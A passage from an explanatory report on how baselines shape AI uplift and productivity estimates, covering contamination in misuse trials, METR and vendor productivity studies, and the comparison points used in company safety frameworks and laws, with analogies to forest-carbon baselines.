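Contamination happens when people in the control group use AI against the rules. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, but a participant with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds.

Contamination makes uplift look smaller. If a share c of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits from it as much as the AI group does, then:

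Measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

In the invented trial from the first section, 40% succeeded with AI and 25% without it, so the true uplift was 15 points. If a fifth of the control group had cheated by using AI, the group's success rate would have risen to 28% and the measured uplift would have fallen to 12 points. A developer hoping for a low figure could benefit from this contamination by enforcing the rules weakly, without doing anything dishonest.

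Hong and colleagues asked participants about AI use when they left the study. Four of the 76 people in the control group, about 5%, admitted using AI in up to a quarter of their sessions. Even if these four had benefited as much as the AI group, the formula suggests that they would have hidden only about 5% of the effect. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but only widespread cheating would have concealed a large benefit.

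Spillover can also let the control group benefit from the AI indirectly. For example, someone in the AI group might explain a useful technique to a friend in the control group. This is a particular risk in schools and workplaces, where classmates and colleagues naturally share techniques.

The practitioners suggested that researchers lend out restricted laptops, schedule the groups at different times, and watch for AI use. They also suggested an amnesty at the end, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

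Removing the cheats from the results changes who is in the control group and undoes part of what random assignment achieved, because people who cheat may be more determined than the rest or may be struggling more. Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis, then checked that leaving out the four people who cheated didn't change the conclusions.

Tighter control also makes the trial less like real life. Hong and colleagues banned email, messaging and posting online, which kept outsiders from helping the control group, but a real novice could ask a friend who had studied biology. If such a friend would help people without AI more than people with it, the trial overstates what AI adds for a novice who has one. The ban may be more realistic for someone working in secret, who can't risk asking.

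Participants can tell which group they are in, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. People who know they have the weaker tools may give up sooner, which would make uplift look larger. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped, while the AI group became less convinced that it had.

### When the model or its users change during a trial

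An AI company may change its model at any time during a trial, whereas a drug keeps the same formula throughout. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, with about two weeks of their trial left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through collecting data and found no significant effect on the results, though only 11% of their participants used it.

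In both trials, the researchers at least knew about the change. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update that didn't change its name. The research team could no longer use the earlier version. In a trial of misuse, extra refusals could lower the measured uplift even if the model's knowledge hadn't changed. The trials by Anthropic and by Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by using models with safeguards removed or switched off.

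Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways the AI model can change during a trial. If everyone in the AI group gets the new model on the same day, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result reflects an AI that changed over several weeks instead of a single model. If only some of the group get the new model, its members are receiving different treatments, and the group's average becomes hard to interpret.

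People's skill with AI can also change. One practitioner said that someone who had never used AI might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of practice. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 0.25 on one molecular biology test, while a model working alone scored 0.49, a sign that the novices weren't getting all they could from AI. Low uplift can therefore mean that people don't yet know how to use a model, and the same model could produce higher uplift a year later.

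### Why the results can't be ranked

The main trials produced numbers that look as if they belong in a league table.

| Trial | Participants | Time | Control group's tools | Control result | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons planning, 2025 | Novices, 8–10 per group | Up to 2 days | "Basic internet resources" | Average score 25% | 63% with Opus 4 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 novices | 39 sessions of 4 hours | Internet; AI, email and messaging blocked | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished |
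| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Internet without AI summaries | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| Anthropic, virus protocol, 2026 | 6 PhD biologists without AI, 12 with Mythos Preview | 16 hours | Internet only | 11.6 critical failures | 4.3 critical failures |

The ratios for the four rows are 2.5, 0.8, 3.4 and 2.7. They don't show that the models in Zhang and colleagues' study were the most dangerous, because each ratio compares a different outcome: the quality of plans, the share of people who finished practical work, the share of correct answers, and the number of errors. The trials also differed in their participants, who were novices in three and biologists with doctorates in one.

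Similar control scores can mean different things. Novices without AI scored 25% in Anthropic's 2025 trial. PhD biologists without AI scored 27% in its 2026 trial, according to *Section 2*, another online summary of the card. The biologists weren't necessarily as weak as the novices, because their task and marking scheme were different.

Suppose two trials differ only in the model they test and what the control group gets. On the task they share, 20% of novices succeed with a search engine, and 45% succeed with a search engine and an expert to advise them. With model A, 50% succeed, and with model B, 60% do. The team that tests model A against the search engine reports an uplift ratio of 2.5, while the team that tests model B against the search engine and the expert reports about 1.3. Ranking the models by these ratios would put the weaker one first.

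This risk is realistic because the practitioners described control groups with very different resources. Some had basic web search, while others had specialist software or access to human experts. Readers often can't find out which resources a control group had. One interviewee said that system cards don't always make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail.

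Time limits can also differ within a single trial. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), one of three groups of novices got three days instead of two because of technical problems.

The most reliable way to rank two models is to test them in the same trial, with the same control group, time limit and graders. Anthropic did most of this in 2025, so its ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4 are much easier to compare with each other than with any other figure here. But the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one.

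## How do productivity studies estimate work without AI?

A productivity study compares how long work takes with AI to how long the same work would have taken without it. Researchers get the time without AI from a randomised control group, from the workers' own estimates, or from an AI model that reads a record of the work and estimates how long a person would have needed. Only the first method requires anyone to do the work without AI. A longer time without AI makes the AI look more useful, which benefits the companies that sell it.

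### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

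METR randomised tasks instead of people. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Every developer therefore worked under both conditions, which kept differences in skill from distorting the comparison. Because developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't pick easier ones for AI.

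On tasks without AI, developers couldn't use chatbots or language-model code completion, but they could use search engines, some of which include AI. METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. On the other tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore measured the effect of allowing AI. Developers didn't use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR examined.

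Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin tosses had happened to give AI slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the team adjusted for this. Nearly everyone had expected the opposite result:

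| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times the tasks took, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But they were wrong about whether AI made them faster.

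The result applies to people who know a large, mature codebase very well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown and expected better results on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models tested are now several generations old.

### Similar control groups, different tasks

GitHub sells the coding assistant Copilot. In a trial published in 2023, researchers from GitHub, its owner Microsoft and MIT asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. The control group worked without Copilot but could search the web. The Copilot group took 56% less time.

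Both control groups worked without an AI assistant but could search the web, so a weaker control group doesn't explain why GitHub found a large time saving and METR a slowdown. The studies differed much more in their tasks and participants. Becker and colleagues object that GitHub's task, writing a basic web server, is unlike most programming work and probably resembles much of the models' training data. Even with a fair control group, a vendor can get a favourable result by choosing a task that suits its product. GitHub may have had an innocent reason for its choice, since a short standard task makes it easy to compare many people.

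The choice of task can even reverse the result within a single experiment. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, funded by Harvard Business School rather than an AI vendor. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more product-development tasks than a control group without AI, and worked 25.1% faster. The researchers also set a business problem that they expected GPT-4 to handle badly, and 84% of the control group solved it, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received a short guide to using it.

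### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, but the team thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the trial.

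Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Others took part but withheld some tasks, which 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had done. One developer, describing issues that would have taken 20 hours by hand, said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Six would each take 4 hours by hand and 3.6 with AI, and the other four would each take 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 64 hours to 29.6, a saving of 54%. If the developer leaves the last four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 10%. The coin toss still gives a fair comparison, but only for the tasks the developer submitted.

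Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This damages the comparison, because the average time without AI comes out too short if people abandon the longest tasks. AI agents can also work unattended for long periods, so developers would switch to something else while waiting and then struggle to say how long the first task had taken.

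METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have refused for that reason. Based on interviews and surveys, the team believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but it can't separate the two effects.

The developers who benefit most from AI are the most reluctant to join a trial, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Adverse selection in forest schemes has the opposite effect, making the schemes look more effective than they are.

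METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI for the whole experiment, but those who dislike the idea would probably refuse to take part. In November 2026 it tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a trial measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how long the work would take without AI.

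### Asking the workers

A survey avoids the refusals because people only have to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, from 1.4 to 2 times. One of these asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

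METR prefers the questions about value, but it doubts the size of the gains reported on all of them. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could examine, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

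Respondents also thought that by March 2025 AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR was measuring a slowdown that spring, though among different people and for time instead of value. The workers in that trial misestimated AI's effect by 39 percentage points, even though they had just done similar tasks with and without it. Most survey respondents have no such recent comparison.

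### Asking an AI model

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used 100,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Claude read each one and estimated how many hours the same work would take a competent professional with the right skills, background and tools. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, including time reading and checking the answers. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. In the most extreme cases, curriculum-planning tasks that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours took users 11 minutes.

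Both figures are estimates, whereas a forest project at least measures the loss inside its boundary by satellite.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. It first tried several wordings of the question on 1,800 conversations. The answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, so the wording mattered little, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Anthropic then asked Claude to estimate how long 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times had taken, based on their titles and descriptions. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The gap was wider on a measure based on the logarithms of the times, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers.

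These correlations show how well Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but not whether its estimates are too high overall. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would still be perfect. The developers in METR's study had correlations of about 0.6 and still got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate task times, especially for short tasks, but underestimated long ones.

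The effect of such an error is easy to calculate. If the estimates of unaided time are k times too long, then:

True saving = 1 − k × (1 − claimed saving)

Claude might estimate that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, a saving of 72 minutes, or 80%. If the task would really have taken 45 minutes without AI, the true saving is 27 minutes, or 60%. Doubling the baseline therefore makes the claimed saving in minutes 2.7 times too high. A claimed saving of 80% would disappear only if the baseline were five times the true time. An inflated forest baseline exaggerates the claimed emissions saving in the same way.

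Anthropic acknowledges that Claude has no record of what users do after a conversation, such as correcting its work. If users spend as much time on a task outside the chat as in it, the 80% saving falls to 60%, and if the estimates of time without AI are also double the true times, it falls to 20%. Anthropic also acknowledges that people probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most, and that it has no real times for the tasks in the conversations. Randomised trials, it notes, have usually found smaller savings. It nevertheless used the estimates to calculate that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted them over ten years.

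Researchers outside Anthropic have since tried similar methods. A METR (2026) researcher used GPT-5 to estimate how long work done with Claude Code, a coding agent, would have taken without AI. The study covered 5,305 records of work by seven METR staff in January 2026. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the person. The study measured time with AI more directly, by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed something. But it checked the estimates of time without AI against only 34 human estimates, not against timed work. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. The researcher treats the results as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI, a research group, took the median of several AI judges' estimates of engineering time and also called the result an upper bound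 on time saved.

### Work that nobody would have done

Even a perfect estimate of how long work would take without AI can give the wrong figure for time saved, because people use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand. In the METR study, one staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and judged that about three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for roughly 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Counting those hours as saved overstates the benefit, just as REDD+ credits do when they are issued for forest that nobody was going to clear.

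The new work may still be worth something, so METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose an analyst uses AI to finish a report in one hour instead of four. The analyst then spends another hour using AI to build a dashboard that would take ten hours without it and is worth as much as one hour of ordinary work.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
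| Old tasks (the report) | 4 hours / 1 hour | 4 times |
| Everything done with AI | 14 hours / 2 hours | 7 times |
| Value | 5 hours' worth of work / 2 hours | 2.5 times |

An AI judge that reads the records would report the figure of 7, but a manager deciding whether to pay for the AI would want the 2.5. METR's trials avoid much of this problem because developers choose each task before they know whether they can use AI. But developers who are used to AI may already be choosing different tasks than they would have without it.

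### Using past output instead

Some researchers compare what people produce now with what they produced before AI, much as a government uses past deforestation to set a reference level. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. A simple economic model gives:

Researcher uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same result. A rough central estimate from METR's 2025 trial was 1.83 times as many lines. Dividing by 1.83 lowers M to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above 2, though some METR colleagues disagree.

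METR also spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results, so the same history again allowed several baselines. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily choose between those baselines.

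A before-and-after comparison also attributes to AI the effects of everything else that changed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reduced this problem by studying 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It used firms that had not yet adopted the tools as the comparison, as forest evaluations use unprotected land. AI raised coding productivity more than it raised the firms' software output, partly because reviewing the code took longer.

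### Can anyone check the estimate?

Claude's estimate of how long a task would take without AI resembles a project developer's forecast of forest loss. Both describe something that didn't happen, and both come from the seller. The developer forecasts in advance and Claude estimates after the work is finished, but Claude's figure is still an estimate. Basing it on the finished work may even inflate it, because a person working alone might have settled for a shorter, less polished answer.

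Productivity baselines are easier to check than forest baselines because other people can do the same task without AI, whereas nobody can rerun a forest without its project. Researchers could draw a random sample of tasks from Claude's conversations, pay professionals to do them without AI, and compare the recorded hours with Claude's estimates. Giving the same task to twenty people would also show how much the time varies from one person to another. Anthropic's check on 1,000 software tasks was a step in this direction, but it covered one occupation and gave Claude a short description instead of a conversation.

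Such checks will get harder if more skilled people refuse to work without AI. Researchers could instead use task times recorded before AI became common, but those records will become outdated as the work changes, just as an old REDD+ reference period does.

Timing people on a task also can't show whether they would have done it without AI. To find out, researchers would have to observe what people do when they lose access to AI. METR has suggested taking AI away from some survey respondents for a month, so that its questions about how much they would pay to keep it are more realistic. If researchers also recorded what those respondents worked on, they could see which tasks people still did by hand and which they dropped.

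## Which point of comparison do AI safety policies and laws use?

In their published safety policies, leading AI companies promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. For several kinds of danger, they judge this by comparing the model with a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 to judge whether the models help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 for one class of weapons, while other companies have compared new models with whatever is already available. A recent baseline benefits a company that wants to release a model with light safeguards, because newer tools are better and the model adds less to them.

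### OpenAI's fixed years

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical".

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known weapon, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so the comparison is mainly with search engines, textbooks and specialist software, though "tools" is slightly ambiguous because some language models already existed in 2021. OpenAI's separate test for which dangers to track is clearer. The danger must be "net new", meaning that attackers couldn't cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with existing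 tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI.

OpenAI's thresholds for AI research use 2024 as the baseline year. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Programmers were already using AI assistants that year, so the baseline includes some help from AI.

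OpenAI's hacking thresholds have no baseline year. A model can reach High by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so if an earlier AI model has already removed a bottleneck, a literal reader could conclude that later models don't reach High by removing it too. But OpenAI mostly defines these thresholds by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Thresholds defined this way can be applied without a control group, but they don't measure how much a model adds to what hackers could already do. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical in hacking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

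OpenAI may soon change these baselines. In August 2026, it promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework when it released Astra in September.

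### Anthropic's 2023 models and its own past progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. It gives no baseline year.

A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs from leading universities. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

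Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes early chatbots, so it is somewhat higher than OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The difference may be small for planning an attack, since the two trials published in 2024 found no significant benefit from language models, though they didn't rule out a moderate one. The policies also cover different threats, with OpenAI's baseline applying to novices making known weapons and Anthropic's to well-funded teams making new ones.

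Anthropic uses past progress as one of its baselines for AI research. A model reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The new pace must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models, which act like a reference period in forest accounting.

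When a threshold requires both comparisons, the higher baseline determines whether it is met. Suppose AI developers' "effective scale", which combines computing power with more efficient methods, used to grow ninefold a year. Without AI's help, growth would now have slowed to threefold a year, but with AI it stays at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with the counterfactual, because threefold growth would take two years to reach ninefold. But the threshold isn't met, because doubling the historical pace would require 81-fold growth a year.

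Anthropic clarified in July that it wouldn't treat the threshold as crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is likely to continue. This is a sensible way to look for a sudden acceleration, but it can miss a large contribution from AI. A forest baseline set from past losses can likewise miss a programme's effect when the programme prevents a rise in deforestation.

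### Companies that compare with what already exists

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Meta's framework of February 2025, like OpenAI's, required a danger to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources. OpenAI added 2021 as an example of the point of comparison and explicitly excluded frontier AI. Without those additions, "existing tools" can include every AI model already on the market, so the baseline rises with each release. Meta also reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a condition a model can hardly meet if a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe.

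Amazon's 2025 framework set its weapons threshold at material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. It left open whether those tools included free chatbots or only sources such as textbooks. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, based its assessment on how much a model added to the tools and information already available. It expressly counted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, among these, so its baseline could move as those models improved.

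### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a baseline year, but information that a model gives out doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the kind of general-purpose AI behind chatbots).

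A company can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. This keeps AI models out of the baseline without fixing the baseline to a particular year. AI output can still enter it if somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a website, because the information then has a public source.

The exclusion also concerns information, while an uplift trial measures what people achieve. Every step of a laboratory method may be public, yet a novice may be unable to work out why the cells keep dying. A model that finds the mistake uses public knowledge but gives help that a web page can't. A company that treated all such help as public information would overlook much of what laboratory trials are designed to measure.

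OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts biological and chemical capabilities into three tiers, which don't all use the same baseline. The middle tier repeats the comparison with the tools of 2021. The lowest tier is for models that give experts minor help or offer a minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The framework gives no year for this second comparison, and search engines now answer many questions with AI.

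Suppose 5% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with a current search engine, and 21% can with a new model. The model adds only one percentage point over the search engine, which puts it in the lowest tier. But its success rate is also more than four times the 2021 rate, which puts it in the middle tier. OpenAI could avoid this overlap by measuring both tiers against tools from the same year.

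Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, so the code leaves the baseline largely to them. But a developer can skip independent outside testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on simple capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and there must be no known difference likely to make the new model riskier.

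A developer could abuse this shortcut if it could compare each model with the one before, because ten negligible increases can add up to a noticeable one. The code limits this problem by generally requiring the reference model to have gone through its own full risk assessment, so a model that used the shortcut usually can't serve as the reference for the next.

### When a company may point to its rivals

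A fixed-year baseline can show that a model is dangerous without determining which safeguards it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed years for some of their thresholds, but they allow themselves to consider other companies' models when choosing safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When does the clause apply? | A rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway |
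| What must the company disclose? | That it is changing its safeguards, with information showing they are still stronger than the rival's | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
| What limits its decision? | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's | Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve if the argument plays a major role |

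OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 10, and OpenAI scored 8 while a rival with an equally capable model scored 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by dropping to 2, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. But if a third company released a similar model with safeguards at 1, both could drop to 2, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for everyone.

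The condition about overall risk should prevent some of these reductions. Attackers would gain a lot from easier access to OpenAI's model if the third company's is expensive or hard to obtain, but much less if it is free to download. OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and a reduction could save it money and attract customers.

OpenAI can also consider rivals' models without using this clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group looks at the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't attach the three conditions to that step. A rival's model could therefore influence the group's recommendation without OpenAI announcing a formal change to its safeguards.

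Anthropic's clause reflects a larger change of policy. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation hasn't yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

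Anthropic has also promised stricter action in some situations. If it has clear evidence that it will soon be the only developer with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic makes no such promise for the case where competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

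Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

### The case for a moving baseline

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. Suppose a freely downloadable model already lets 26% of novices complete a dangerous task, and a new model would let 26.5% do so. Withholding the new model would do little to stop attackers, who can use the existing one, and would deny it to doctors, programmers and others with legitimate uses. Comparing the new model with the tools available in 2021 would make its release look far more consequential than it is.

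The comparison must use what attackers can actually get from the existing model. If the rival's model has strong safeguards, most attackers may get no further with it than with a search engine, even though the unrestricted model could take them to 26%. A developer that compares its release with the rival's unrestricted model would then underestimate the danger its release adds. OpenAI's clause deals with this by applying only when the rival lacks comparable safeguards.

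A baseline fixed to a past year also becomes harder to test against as time passes. Nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021, because websites have changed and search engines work differently. Companies retire old AI models, so a team testing against the best models of 2023 may have to use substitutes. Participants have changed too, because many people have since learned skills from AI.

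Nearly every new model may also eventually exceed a baseline from 2021, and the comparison would then no longer distinguish a model that adds a little danger from one that adds a lot. This isn't a reason to drop the safeguards, because a model that gives novices dangerous help still does so when several other companies' models do the same.

### How small steps add up

The main argument against a moving baseline is that it can allow a series of small increases without anyone approving the total. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI. Companies release four models, each slightly better than the last. The rule allows a release if it raises the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

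| Model | Success rate | Rise over the previous model | Rise over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | | |
| First | 12% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Second | 19% | 7 points | 14 points |
| Third | 26% | 7 points | 21 points |
| Fourth | 33% | 7 points | 28 points |

With a moving baseline, all four models pass, but the success rate rises by 28 percentage points in total, nearly three times the limit. If 1,000 people attempted the task each year, 50 would succeed without AI and 330 would succeed with the fourth model.

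If the baseline were set before any of these models existed, the second model would fail. If the company instead set the baseline in the year of the first model, the second would pass and the third would fail. The later baseline therefore allows one more release before the limit applies and raises the permitted success rate from 15% to 22%.

Alaga and Chen raised this objection to moving baselines in 2025, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI that October. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the large laboratory trial, calls the problem "risk creep". It can happen without any company making a mistake or hiding anything. The developer of the fourth model can correctly report that its release adds 7 points, even though AI in total adds more.

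Competition can hide the increase further. Suppose company A releases the first and third models and company B releases the second and fourth. A's own models have gone from 12% to 26%, a rise of 14 points, so the third model would fail if A compared it only with its own previous one. If A instead compares it with the best model on the market, the baseline is B's 19% and the model passes. B can then use A's 26% as the baseline for the fourth model, so each company's release makes the other's next increase look smaller.

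A limit set as a ratio has a similar problem. The first model multiplies the success rate by 2.4, the second by about 1.6, the third by 1.4 and the fourth by 1.3. The increases get smaller as the baseline rises, but together they multiply the original rate by 6.6. Anthropic used a fivefold increase as one of its tests in 2025. The third model would exceed that limit, at 5.2 times, if compared with people working without AI, but no model would come close if compared with the previous one.

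Small steps are also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting one of the 7-point rises, a trial would need about 250 to 660 people per group, depending on which two models it compared. To detect the whole rise from 5% to 33%, it would need fewer than 30 per group. A company running trials of ordinary size could therefore find no significant difference at any of the four steps, even though a similar trial comparing the fourth model with no AI would easily show an effect.

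Rules about when to do a new assessment can allow the same kind of drift. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those it has already publicly analysed for risk. Each model in the example might not count as "significantly" more capable, and after a short analysis of one model, the next would need its own only if it were significantly more capable than that one. Anthropic limits the drift by also publishing a full risk report on all its publicly released models every three to six months. It promises to acknowledge in these reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. In the example, readers should therefore learn about the 33% as well as the 7 points. That would make the build-up visible, but it wouldn't by itself stop the fourth release.

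### What happens when a forest scheme updates its baseline

Forest schemes make the same choice when they decide whether to update a reference period. Suppose a country loses 100,000 hectares of forest a year, then starts a REDD+ programme, and losses fall to 80,000 and stay there. With the original reference period, the country can claim a saving of 20,000 hectares every year. If the scheme later switches to the five most recent years, the baseline drops to 80,000 and the claimed saving falls to zero.

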